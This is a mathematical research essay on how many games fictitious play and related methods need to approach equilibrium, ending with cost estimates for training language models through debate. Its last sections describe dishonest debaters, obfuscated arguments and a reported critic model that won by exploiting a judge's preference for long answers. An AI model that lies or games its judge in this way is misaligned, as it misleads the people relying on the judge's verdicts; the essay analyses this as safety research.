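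These NFSP players may have lost because they had too few rounds of fictitious play. They learned with PPO, so the weakness of DQN can't explain the result. For every game except the smallest, Yu and colleagues set the budget at 25 outer iterations with 10,000 updates each. If each outer iteration corresponds to one best response, NFSP had only 25 rounds. Exact fictitious play on rock-paper-scissors, with the tie-breaking rule from the hand calculation, still has a gap of 0.32 after 25 rounds. Yu and colleagues also tuned the penalty strength for NashPG, MMD and R-NaD by testing a range of values on two small games, but they describe no similar search for NFSP.

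Yu and colleagues could not compute exact exploitability in the three largest games, so they trained a PPO opponent against each finished strategy and measured how much the opponent won. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a simple fighting game, uses the same approach to compare versions of PPO with prioritised fictitious self-play, which trains against past opponents and selects the harder ones more often.

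Such tests can also show how far all the methods are from equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that trained opponents won 99% of games on either side against a PPO policy that had only learned to play alone. They won 97% on one side and 88% on the other against PSRO, and 96% and 91% against PPO players that had trained against each other. Training against opponents helped a little, but PSRO's added complexity made no clear difference, and all of these policies remained easy to exploit.

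A growing collection of strategies is also an advantage in some games. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) compares its policy-gradient method with NFSP, PSRO and PPO on one-shot games with a continuous range of actions. In some of these games, every equilibrium strategy uses infinitely many actions. PSRO came closer to equilibrium than the new method in one game, because it adds a strategy to its mixture in every round, while the new method's mixture has a limited number of components.

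## From iterations to samples

The convergence theorems for fictitious play count rounds, but a program that has to learn its best responses pays in games. If round $t$ uses $b_t$ games to learn the two players' best responses and $f_t$ games to fit their average strategies, then $T$ rounds cost

$$N = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (b_t + f_t)$$

games in total, or $T(b+f)$ if every round costs the same.

A program can avoid fitting, so that $f = 0$, by keeping every past response and picking one at random before each game, but it then has to store $T$ networks per player. Training an average-policy network instead requires recorded games and introduces errors. Suppose the network behaves differently from the true average in at most a share $\eta$ of games, whatever the opponent does. The opponent's best payoff then changes by at most $\eta R$, where $R$ is the payoff range. With payoffs between −1 and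 1, two networks that are each wrong in 1% of games can add up to 0.04 to the gap.

The number of games needed for learning, $b$, depends on how accurate the responses must be. Randomness in the outcomes sets a minimum. If games end in a win or a loss and two replies differ by $\delta$ in expected payoff, telling which is better takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ games, or about 10,000 for $\delta = 0.01$. Finding a good reply among many usually takes far more games.

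### How response errors reach the gap

The required accuracy is easy to work out if one player minimises regret. Let the row player use a rule such as Hedge, and let the column player answer each current strategy $x_t$ with a $y_t$ that is within $\delta_t$ of the best response. Write $r$ for the row player's average regret after $T$ rounds and $\bar\delta$ for the average of the errors. Then

$$\max_i (A\bar y)_i = r + \frac1T\sum_t x_t^\top A y_t \;\le\; r + \frac1T\sum_t \Big[\min_j (A^\top x_t)_j + \delta_t\Big] \;\le\; r + \bar\delta + \min_j (A^\top \bar x)_j .$$

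The equality is the definition of regret, and the first inequality uses the accuracy of the responses. The second holds because no single column can do better against the whole sequence than a fresh best column in every round. Moving the last term to the left gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar x, \bar y) \le r + \bar\delta .$$

The errors are averaged, so a few badly trained responses among thousands do little harm. For a gap of 0.1, we can allow 0.05 for regret and 0.05 for response errors. With 1,000 actions, Hedge gets its average regret down to 0.05 within 5,527 rounds. Training each response to an accuracy of 0.05 takes at least about 400 games, so the column player's learning alone takes about 2.2 million games. The number of rounds and the number of games per response both grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$ as the target gap $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so halving the gap takes 16 times as many games.

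This derivation doesn't work for plain fictitious play, where $y_t$ is a response to the average of the row player's past strategies, not to $x_t$. A good response to that average can do badly against $x_t$, so the first inequality fails.

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, remark that one player could use their low-regret algorithm while the other follows fictitious play. In general, one player's low regret is not enough to close the gap. Suppose the row player in Matching Pennies has a third action that always loses 1. The column player follows fictitious play, so the row player can predict every move. The row player alternates between matching the column player's choice, which wins 1, and playing the third action. Its total stays near zero, which is also what always playing heads or always playing tails would have earned, so it has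 no regret. But half of its average strategy is the losing action, and the gap stays at 1/2.

When both players follow fictitious play, small errors can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors both players keep their current action until another one is ahead by $\delta$ in average payoff. Every response is then within $\delta$ of the best. Let $a$ be the average payoff of the new action at the moment of a switch, and suppose that a run of rock takes up a fraction $h$ of all the rounds played by its end. Rock's cumulative score doesn't change during the run, so its average falls from $a$ to $(1-h)a$. Paper must then be at $(1-h)a + \delta$. If the cycle repeats at the same size, this equals $a$, so $\delta = ha$. Paper started the run at $\delta - 2a$, because the three payoffs sum to zero, and gained one point per round, so

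$$(1-h)(\delta - 2a) + h = a .$$

For small $\delta$ this gives $h \approx 3a$, so $a \approx \sqrt{\delta/3}$. The gap is twice the top payoff, so it peaks near $2\sqrt{\delta/3}$ in every cycle. With $\delta = 0.01$, the gap eventually moves between about 0.11 and 0.13, and further play does not bring it below that range.

To hold the gap at 0.01, the players would need responses accurate to about 0.000075. In this game, the error has to shrink like $\varepsilon^2$, so the number of games needed to compare two actions grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Errors in random directions would widen the gap less because they partly cancel, but a learner that is slow to change its response makes the kind of error in this example.

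### Learning from payoffs alone

Some algorithms do away with the inner loop by updating the strategy a little after every game, so their iteration count is also their sample complexity. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, analyse one in which each player sees only its own payoffs. The player doesn't know the matrix and never sees the opponent's actions. It keeps a strategy $\pi$ and an estimate $q(a)$ of what each action earns. In game $k$ it updates the strategy, plays an action drawn from it, and uses the resulting payoff $\rho_k$ to correct the estimate for that action:

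$$\pi \leftarrow \pi + \beta_k\,\big(\sigma_\tau(q) - \pi\big), \qquad q(a_k) \leftarrow q(a_k) + \alpha_k\,\big(\rho_k - q(a_k)\big).$$

Here $\sigma_\tau(q)$ is a softened best response of the kind Hedge uses, with probabilities proportional to $e^{q(a)/\tau}$. The strategy $\pi$ is a running average of past softened responses, so the method is related to fictitious play. The step $\beta_k$ must be much smaller than $\alpha_k$ so that the estimates keep up with the opponent's changing strategy. An earlier version of the work, *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023), called the method "doubly smoothed" because it softens the response and takes small steps towards it.

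Chen and colleagues proved that $O(1/\varepsilon)$ games suffice to come within $\varepsilon$ of a Nash distribution, a pair of strategies that are softened best responses to each other. A Nash distribution is only an approximate equilibrium, so this bound is not directly comparable with the rates for fictitious play, though it looks better than all of them. With $n$ actions, the duality gap of a Nash distribution can be as large as $2\tau \ln n$, where $\tau$ sets the amount of softening. Guaranteeing a small gap therefore requires a small $\tau$, but the constant in the $O(1/\varepsilon)$ bound grows exponentially in $1/\tau$.

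The exponential comes from actions that the player almost never tries. The proof guarantees each action a probability of at least

$$\ell_\tau = \frac{1}{(n-1)\,e^{2/\tau} + 1}.$$

For ten actions and a gap of 0.1, $\tau$ must be about 0.022, which makes $\ell_\tau$ about $10^{-41}$. A player who tries an action that rarely can't keep its payoff estimate up to date. The theorem also requires the ratio of the two step sizes to be smaller than a multiple of $\ell_\tau^3$, and the upper bound on the number of games then exceeds $10^{250}$. Chen and colleagues therefore added explicit exploration, which reduces the number of games required for a true Nash equilibrium to order $\varepsilon^{-8}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

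Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, found that the exponential isn't inherent in softened responses. They first considered players who know the matrix and see each other's mixed strategies. Let $V$ be the sum of the two players' best payoffs when each also earns a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of its own strategy. $V$ is at least as large as the duality gap, and each round satisfies

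$$V_{k+1} \le (1-\beta_k)\,V_k + \frac{2n^2\beta_k^2}{\tau} + 2\beta_k\,\tau \ln n .$$

The factor $1-\beta_k$ gives the same steady decline as in continuous-time fictitious play. The second term is the overshoot. Without softening, it can be proportional to the step $\beta_k$, because a player may use an action for a whole round even though it is no longer best. Softening makes the response change gradually, so the overshoot is proportional to $\beta_k^2$. The last term is the error that softening adds.

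With a constant step $\beta$, the gap settles at no more than $2n^2\beta/\tau + 2\tau \ln n$. Choosing $\tau$ proportional to $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ makes both terms small, and the effect of the starting point fades after about $1/\beta$ rounds. Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes at most $n^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds in every zero-sum game, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Plain fictitious play has no such guarantee. The constants are large, however. For ten actions and a gap of 0.1, the bound is roughly 5 million rounds, while Hedge needs at most 1,843.

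For players who see only their own payoffs, Faizal and colleagues divide each correction of $q$ by the probability of the action just played. Rare actions then get larger corrections when they are played, which makes the estimates right on average. These corrections become very noisy as the probability approaches zero, but each game reduces an action's probability under $\pi$ by at most a fraction $\beta$. An action that starts at probability $1/n$ therefore still has probability at least about $(1-\beta)^k/n$ after $k$ games. A run lasts on the order of $(1/\beta)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ games, so this probability stays above a power of $\varepsilon$. The final bound is of order $n^{10}/\varepsilon^{8+\nu}$ for any $\nu > 0$, with a larger constant for smaller $\nu$.

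| Method | What a player sees | Rounds or games needed, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Faizal and colleagues, full information | matrix and opponent's mixed strategy | $n^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Chen and colleagues, no added exploration | own payoffs | $1/\varepsilon$ to a Nash distribution, with a constant exponential in $1/\tau$ |
| Chen and colleagues, with exploration | own payoffs | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ |
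| Faizal and colleagues, minimal information | own payoffs | $n^{10}/\varepsilon^{8+\nu}$ |

An exponent of 8 means that halving the gap takes 256 times as many games. These are upper bounds, and other methods have lower ones with the same feedback. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers have lowered the bound for algorithms based on mirror descent from $\varepsilon^{-8}$ to $\varepsilon^{-5}$ and then $\varepsilon^{-4}$. All these results concern the players' latest strategies. If only the average strategies need to be close to equilibrium, versions of Hedge for payoff-only feedback need about $n \ln n/\varepsilon^2$ games.

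The bounds grow with powers of $n$, so they are useless for a game tree written as a matrix, where $n$ is the number of complete plans. Chen and colleagues also extend their method to stochastic games, in which the players' actions determine both the payoffs and the next state. They treat each state as a small matrix game and again obtain $\varepsilon^{-8}$. However, both players must see the current state, so the extension does not cover poker and other games with hidden information.

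### What a best-response oracle cannot do

A best-response oracle seems to offer a way round the dependence on $n$, since it searches all the actions at once. Hazan and Koren proved that in general it helps much less than one might hope. In their model, an algorithm faces an unknown $N \times N$ matrix with entries between 0 and 1 and can ask two kinds of question:

- It can name a row and a column and learn the payoff.
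- It can submit a mixed strategy for one player, as a list of the actions used and their probabilities, and receive a single action that is a best response to it. If several are equally good, the oracle may return any of them.

Each answer takes one unit of time, however long the list is. But the algorithm has to write the list, so its running time is at least the number of different rows and columns it has named. Hazan and Koren proved that any algorithm, even a randomised one, needs time of at least order $\sqrt N/\log^3 N$ to guarantee getting within 1/4 of the game's value with probability above 2/3. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) restates this result as holding even if every payoff is −1 or 1, as in a game that one side wins and the other loses.

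The bound applies to running time, not to the number of oracle calls, since one call can contain a list of $\sqrt N$ actions. In fictitious play, however, each round adds at most one new action per player to the lists, so the number of rounds must also be at least of order $\sqrt N/\log^3 N$ in the worst case.

In the hard example, the actions are the $N = 2^d$ strings of $d$ bits, and each string has a height. Only one string, the summit, is higher than all its neighbours, the strings that differ from it in a single bit. Each player names a string. The column player receives 1 if its string is higher and 0 otherwise, except that when both name the summit, it receives 1/4 if the summit's height is even and 3/4 if it is odd. Both players should name the summit, so the value of the game is 1/4 or 3/4, and anyone who knows it to within less than 1/4 knows whether the summit's height is even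 or odd.

The summit is a best response to any list of strings, but any string higher than all those on the opponent's list is also a best response to that list. The oracle returns the highest string among those on the list and their neighbors, so each call climbs only one step. David Aldous studied this kind of search in 1983, and Scott Aaronson later improved his result, showing that the search can take on the order of $2^{d/2}/d^2$ height measurements. The oracle measures only about $d$ heights for each string the algorithm names, so dividing the number of measurements by $d$ gives the bound.

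Hazan and Koren also give an algorithm that finds an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in about $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$ time, so the lower bound is tight up to logarithmic factors. Without a best-response oracle, the time has to grow in proportion to $N$ rather than $\sqrt N$. If we ignore its constant, the lower bound is about a billion for $N = 2^{100}$, but for $N = 2^{30}$ it is close to 1 and therefore uninformative.

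Real games can avoid the bound because their actions are related. In the hard example, a string's height gives almost no information about the heights of distant strings, but in a game tree, two plans that agree at most information states earn similar payoffs against most opponents, and the payoff is a sum over the paths through the tree. Counterfactual regret minimisation uses this structure, so its guarantee for River poker depends on the 2,000 information states and not on the number of plans, whose square root is about $10^{301}$. Hazan and Koren mention the same effect when payoffs are linear in a small number of quantities, as when a player chooses a route through a network and the total loss is the sum of the losses on each road. Follow-the-perturbed-leader then runs in time polynomial in $\log N$.

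The hard example would also take only one call if the oracle returned the summit whenever the summit was among the best responses. A neural network trained on many opponents may well find replies that work against many opponents, but no theorem guarantees this. Fictitious play with a learned oracle has to rely on such regularities in any very large game.

### Warm starts

So far every response has been learned from scratch, but the previous response is usually a good starting point. The opponent's average moves by only $1/t$ in round $t$, which adds at most $R/t to the gap between that response and the best one. A response within $\delta/2$ of the best therefore stays within $\delta$ for about $\delta t/(2R)$ more rounds. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 25 rounds at $t = 10{,}000$ and 250 rounds at $t = 100{,}000$. A program that relearned only when necessary would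 need about 280 new responses between rounds 10,000 and 20,000, and no more than that between rounds 20,000 and 40,000.

This is the policy that stalled in rock-paper-scissors. Players who keep an old response for as long as it is within 0.01 of the best end up with a gap above 0.1. To reach a small gap, the program has to detect a change of best response soon after it happens, which takes a very large number of games late in a run. At $t = 10{,}000$, one more round of rock raises paper's average payoff relative to rock's by about 0.0001. Detecting such a difference from wins and losses takes on the order of $10^8$ games. A program that compares the two with 10,000 games can detect a difference of 0.01, but by then it is about 100 rounds late, and each late round adds 2 to the total gap.

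Warm starts work very well while the best response stays the same. By Wang's formula for rock-paper-scissors, ordinary play switches only about 133 times in the 17,800 rounds it needs to reach a gap of 0.01. In all the other rounds, the previous response is still exactly right. The number of switches also limits what a warm start can save in other games. Because the total gap grows only at switches, a gap that falls like $t^{-1/3}$ requires about 10,000 switches in a million rounds, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 at Karlin's rate. Warm starts therefore save the smallest share of rounds in the games where fictitious play needs the most.

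The number of games a learner needs to switch to a new best response depends on what it has kept from earlier training. A policy network that plays an action with probability 0.0001 tries it only once in 10,000 games on average, so learning that the action has become the best one may take a long time. An action-value network keeps an estimate for every action and can switch as soon as the order of the estimates changes, but only if it has tried the neglected actions recently enough. If the new best response is a long plan that the player has never used, neither network has much relevant experience to learn from.

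A program can also save old responses and return to them. Hazan and Koren note that the regret of follow-the-leader grows with the number of times the leader changes, even if the lead passes back and forth among a few actions. Their algorithm tracks recent leaders and has an average regret of order $\sqrt{L \log(LT)/T}$, where $L$ is the number of different leaders. In rock-paper-scissors, $L$ is 3 no matter how often the leader changes.

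Reuse can save even more games when a program learns its responses. Once the program has stored $L$ responses, it can estimate the payoff of each against every other, put the estimates in a table, and run fictitious play on the table without playing any more games. In a symmetric game, 50 stored responses form 1,225 pairs. At 10,000 games per pair, filling the table takes about 12 million games. After that, the program needs new games only to look for a response outside the table that beats the current average, and to test that response against the stored ones.

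## What best-response averaging would cost for language-model debate

Debate between language models is easy to write down as a game, but the game is far too large to enumerate. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the original proposal mentions the zero-sum property without formalising or analysing the game. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a definition that fits most versions:

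1. Chance draws a question $x$.
2. Debater A gives an answer.
3. A and B exchange messages, each of which may depend on the question and on all earlier messages.
4. A verifier, which can consult the human judge, reads the exchange. A receives a payoff $V$ between −1 and 1, and B receives $-V$.

An information state is then the question plus the transcript so far. An action is the next statement, which is a sequence of tokens (word fragments). The payoff is the judge's expected verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it is already a behavioural strategy for this game. The transcript contains everything a debater has said, so by Kuhn's theorem a single strategy can replace any random choice among past debaters, although a network would still have to learn it.

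Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model on a game of this kind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One copy solves a mathematics problem and another criticises the solution. If a fraction $r$ of the judge's votes goes to the solver, the solver receives $r$ and the critic $1-r$, which is the same game on a different scale. The researchers also penalise a player for exceeding a word limit, without giving the lost reward to the opponent. The payoffs therefore add up to a constant only once the debaters have learned to avoid the penalties.

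### What the theory asks of training

According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), debate produces an aligned agent only if training converges to a Nash equilibrium in which both copies try to help the user. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and his co-authors hoped that some version of gradient descent would find such an equilibrium, but knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge to one.

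A debater must also be able to compute its best response. The original analysis assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, and fictitious play would need such a response in every round. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. In exchange, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. The theorem shows that an efficient honest strategy exists, but it doesn't bound the number of debates a network would need to learn it.

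Debates can be much shorter if the debaters repeatedly split a claim into subclaims and follow only one of them. But this lets a dishonest debater split an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent can't find the flaw, even if both debaters know there is one. The winning reply counts towards the duality gap because it exists, but the opponent couldn't learn to find it with any feasible amount of training.

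The 2025 protocol is meant to prevent this. A prover splits the claim, an estimator gives each subclaim a probability, and the prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it gains nothing by hiding it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse the game through a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then responds. In the approximate version, the estimator's reply to every prover strategy must come within $\alpha$ of the best reply, and the prover's strategy must come within $\alpha$ of the best strategy against such replies.

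Averaging provides only the prover's half of this equilibrium. If the averages have a gap of $g$, the prover's average guarantees a payoff within $g$ of the game's value, and by the minimax theorem no commitment can guarantee more than that value. Averaging does not provide the estimator, because the proof constructs it by repeatedly playing a fixed prover against itself, while averaging combines responses to earlier provers. One could train a new estimator against the final prover, or let the prover minimise regret while the estimator responds to the current prover at each step.

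### Counting strategies

Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and that every statement is 200 tokens long. There are then $10^{1000}$ possible statements. In a debate on one fixed question, with one opening by A and one reply by B, A has $10^{1000}$ pure strategies. A pure strategy for B has to fix a reply to every possible opening, so B has

$$\left(10^{1000}\right)^{10^{1000}} = 10^{10^{1003}}$$

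of them. The table shows how many rounds the earlier bounds require for a gap of 0.1 in this two-statement debate.

| Method | Rounds that guarantee a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Fictitious play, Robinson's bound without its constant | $10^{10^{10^{1003}}}$ |
| Hedge over complete plans | $5 \times 10^{1005}$ |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | $4 \times 10^{3002}$ |

Counterfactual regret minimisation does worse than Hedge here because its bound grows with the number of information states, and each possible opening puts B in a different state.

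*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies a simpler version in which each player picks one text out of $N$. It repeats Hazan and Koren's conclusion that, with an exact best-response oracle, an efficient algorithm can't avoid regret of order $\sqrt N$ in general. If the oracle can add random noise to the score of every text, follow-the-perturbed-leader has an expected regret of order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$. For $N = 10^{1000}$ the logarithm is only about 2,300, so with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a constant of 1, a gap of 0.1 would take roughly 900,000 rounds. However, the oracle has to search $10^{1000}$ texts, each with its own random number, and there is no obvious way to do that with a trained language model. Chen and colleagues tried simpler kinds of noise in small debate experiments and report better outcomes in some scenarios.

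None of these bounds helps to predict how long debate training would take. Any useful estimate has to assume a convergence rate.

### A conditional estimate

The estimate below rests on six assumptions.

- A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so a gap of 0.1 is worth five percentage points of win rate to the two debaters together.
- The gap falls either as in rock-paper-scissors, like $4/(3\sqrt t)$, or like $t^{-1/3}$ with a constant of 1.
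- One model argues both sides, so each round needs only one new response.
- Learning a response takes as many debates as one published training run.
- The learned response is as good as an exact best response.
- The program stores every past response instead of fitting an average strategy. (If it trains only small sets of added weights, known as low-rank adapters, storing hundreds of past debaters is cheap.)

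The training run in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) works out to about 20,000 judged debates. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to argue about short stories that the judge could not read. In each of two iterations, they collected 7,512 pairs of speeches on 1,252 questions, with three pairs from each of 2,504 branching debates. In a branching debate, one side writes two openings and then two second speeches after each opening. This leads to four verdicts per branching debate, or about 10,000 judged debates per iteration.

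Arnesen and colleagues trained on comparisons between better and worse speeches instead of using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A policy-gradient run with 100 updates of 512 debates each would use 51,200 debates, making the totals below about two and a half times as large.

The stories are more than 10,000 tokens long and each debate has four speeches. If a debater rereads the story before every speech, a debate takes about 40,000 tokens.

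| Assumed rate | Target gap | Best responses | Debates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.1 | 180 | 3.6 million | $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.05 | 710 | 14 million | $5.7 \times 10^{11}$ |
| $t^{-1/3}$ | 0.1 | 1,000 | 20 million | $8 \times 10^{11}$ |
| $t^{-1/3}$ | 0.05 | 8,000 | 160 million | $6.4 \times 10^{12}$ |

At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, the debaters' reading would cost between $14,000 and $640,000. The judge and the weight updates would add to this. With a model that costs a hundred times as much per token, the reading would cost between $1.4 million and $64 million. Averaging therefore looks affordable with a small model if the assumptions hold, but with a large one it would multiply the cost of an already expensive training run by several hundred or several thousand.

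Warm starts would lower these totals. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response changes only about 13 times in the first 180 rounds and about 27 times in the first 710. Suppose learning a new response takes the full 20,000 debates, and updating the old one in each remaining round takes 2,000. The total for a gap of 0.1 then falls from 3.6 million debates to about 600,000, and for a gap of 0.05 from 14 million to 1.9 million.

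The slower rate requires more switches because the total gap grows only when a best response changes. With payoffs between −1 and 1, a gap of 0.1 after 1,000 rounds requires at least 50 switches, and a gap of 0.05 after 8,000 rounds requires at least 200. The totals are at least 2.9 million and 20 million debates, respectively. Under these assumptions, warm starts cut the number of debates by a factor of six to eight, but it isn't known in advance which rounds need a full run.

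Each run could also take less compute. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep training stable while both debaters changed. Fictitious play might not need this cut, because the opponent's average strategy stays fixed while a response is being trained.

### What a noisy judge adds

If a debater wins with probability $p$, the win rate measured over $n$ debates has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For evenly matched debaters this is $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes 2,500 debates.

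Responses may need to be much more accurate than the estimate above assumes. If rock-paper-scissors players are slow to switch, holding the gap at 0.1 requires responses accurate to 0.0075, or less than 0.4 percentage points in win rate. Measuring a single win rate that precisely takes about 18,000 debates, nearly as many as the estimate allows for a whole response. For a gap of 0.05, the same calculation gives about 280,000 debates. If every response needed that many, 710 responses would take about 200 million debates instead of 14 million. This case is pessimistic because it assumes that every error delays a switch, but it shows that we can't assume the number of debates per response will stay the same as the target gap shrinks.

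These figures treat each verdict as a single win or loss. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight independent votes on each debate and used the average as the reward. Averaging helps only if the judge's votes on the same transcript vary. Suppose the judge favours the first debater with probability 0.8 for half of the transcripts and 0.2 for the other half. A single vote has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from differences between transcripts and 0.16 from the judge's own randomness. Averaging eight votes reduces the second part to 0.02. Reaching a standard error of one percentage point then takes 1,100 debates instead of 2,500, but requires 8,800 judge votes.

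Judge errors can also make differences between debaters harder to detect. If the judge gives the wrong verdict in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of debates, regardless of who is arguing, every difference in payoff shrinks by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, and detecting it takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many debates. That is 2.8 times as many when $\varepsilon$ is 20% and 25 times when it is 40%. The equilibria don't change, but the gap shrinks by the same factor as the payoff differences. At a 40% error rate, a gap of 0.1 under the noisy judge corresponds to a gap of 0.5 under an accurate one.

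Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for persuading a judge of the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was part of the problem because its verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

### Measuring the gap

Learned best responses can only bound the gap from below. Write $u(x,y)$ for A's expected payoff when A plays $x$ and B plays $y$. If a learner finds a response $\beta_A$ to B's average strategy $\bar y$ and a response $\beta_B$ to A's average strategy $\bar x$, then

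$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar x, \bar y) \ge u(\beta_A, \bar y) - u(\bar x, \beta_B) .$$

If both responses were guaranteed to be within $\delta$ of the best, the true gap could exceed the right-hand side by at most $2\delta$, but nobody has such a guarantee for language models. A measured gap of 0.02 may mean that the debaters are close to equilibrium, or that training failed to find an argument that would win almost every debate.

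The measurement also has sampling error. With 2,500 debates for each of the two payoffs, the standard error of the difference is about 0.028, so a gap of 0.1 would be detectable but a gap of 0.05 might not be. Reducing the standard error to 0.0125 takes 12,800 debates per payoff. These have to be new debates, because if the same ones were used to select the best of several learned responses, luck would inflate the winner's score and the estimate might exceed the true gap.

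Published debate studies have mostly compared a model with earlier or later versions of itself. Arnesen and colleagues summarised a round-robin tournament between checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with Elo ratings. Three debaters who beat one another in a circle by the same margin would all get the same rating, so Elo ratings can't reveal such a cycle. Kenton and colleagues matched each solver against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, and saw no clear cycling. A table of such matches gives a lower bound on the gap, since each checkpoint is one possible response. But checkpoints from the same run tend to have the same weaknesses, so the true gap can be much larger than this bound.

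### How many strategies really differ?

Most of the $10^{1000}$ possible statements are nonsense, and many of the rest are paraphrases of one another. If every strategy can be replaced by one from a small set without changing any payoff by more than $\varepsilon$, then a pair of strategies built from the small set has a gap at most $2\varepsilon$ larger in the full game than in the small game. The size of the vocabulary would then hardly matter.

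This approach could require far fewer debates. Suppose that 20 representatives are enough and that finding each one takes a single run of 20,000 debates, for a total of 400,000. Filling in the payoff table for all 190 pairs, with 2,500 debates per pair, takes another 475,000. That brings the total to 875,000 debates, and linear programming can solve the table.

A result by Kenton and colleagues gives this idea some support. Rewards carried over to new problems better when they trained on an LLM judge's verdicts than when they trained on correct answers. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one. If so, there may be few distinct ways to manipulate a judge, even if there are many distinct ways to be right or wrong about the subject.

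The claim that the arguments themselves fall into a few types is harder to defend. Two criticisms of a proof can look almost identical when only one identifies the real error. In Hazan and Koren's hard example, the value of the game depends on a single string among $2^d$, and a debate about an obfuscated argument could also depend on a single subclaim. The table would then be missing the entry that decides the game. Convergence can also be slow when there are few strategies. Wang's game has only ten actions per player and a rate of $t^{-1/3}$.

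### Debates in which nothing is hidden

Rock-paper-scissors may be a poor model for some forms of debate. If the debaters take turns and both see the whole transcript, the game has perfect information, like chess or Go. One can solve such a game backwards by finding the best last statement for every possible transcript, then the best statement before it, and so on. Neither player needs to randomise, even if the judge's verdicts are random. Conversely, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* treats any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins it.

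*AI safety via debate* gives two exceptions as reasons to speak of Nash equilibria instead of optimal play. One is simultaneous turns, which Arnesen and colleagues used. If a debater can prepare for only one of two attacks, the opponent has a reason to be unpredictable, as in Matching Pennies. The other is limited capacity. A debater who has noticed a weakness in an argument knows something that an opponent with less time or skill doesn't, even though both see the same words. *AI safety via debate* suggests reducing this problem by letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns.

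Even when no one needs to randomise, training only against the latest opponent can fail. The three authors describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because no one is lying, and then lose to a debater who starts lying again. The table gives A's payoffs in a small game that shows how this happens.

| | B refutes lies | B lets lies pass |
|---|---|---|
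| A is honest | 0 | 0 |
| A lies | −1 | 1 |

Against an honest A, B earns the same whether it plans to refute lies or let them pass. Suppose B breaks this tie by letting lies pass, like a network that loses a skill it no longer uses, and A is honest when indifferent. Suppose also that each player responds only to the other's latest strategy, starting from an honest A and a B that lets lies pass. Then A begins to lie, B begins to refute, A returns to honesty, and B stops refuting. This four-round cycle repeats forever.

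Under fictitious play, from the same start, A lies in rounds 2, 3 and 4. From round 5 on, A is always honest and B is always ready to refute, because the three lies stay in A's average. The total gap is 3 from round 2 on, so the gap of the averages is $3/t$. This gap falls to 0.1 after 30 rounds, compared with about 180 in rock-paper-scissors. The latest pair of strategies has a gap of zero by round 5.

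In a game like this, past opponents are useful for training, but the final strategy doesn't have to be the average. A smaller pool of past opponents might work just as well. *AI safety via debate* mentions such pools as a remedy that sometimes works, and notes that the first version of AlphaGo used one while later versions did not. Averaging would then require far fewer resources than the table suggests, although nobody has shown that realistic debates behave like this small game.

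### What the gap doesn't measure

A small gap shows that neither debater could do much better under the given judge, which is a different matter from honesty. The two are connected only if lying loses. Suppose that B has an equilibrium strategy against which every lie earns A at least $d$ less than the value of the game. If A lies in a fraction $p$ of debates, B can hold A's payoff at least $pd$ below the value, so

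$$p \le \frac{\mathrm{Gap}}{d} .$$

In the small game above, $d = 1$. After 30 rounds the gap is 0.1 and A's average strategy lies 10% of the time, the most the bound allows. If the judge gives the wrong verdict at random in 40% of debates, $d$ falls to 0.2, and A could lie half of the time with the same gap of 0.1.

If the judge rewards certain falsehoods, there is no positive $d$, and debaters who use those falsehoods can be exactly at equilibrium. In practice, before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of criticisms, the critic won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. They think debate training leads to this kind of exploitation unless something restrains the players. More rounds of best-response averaging would only have brought the debaters closer to equilibrium in a game with a flawed judge.

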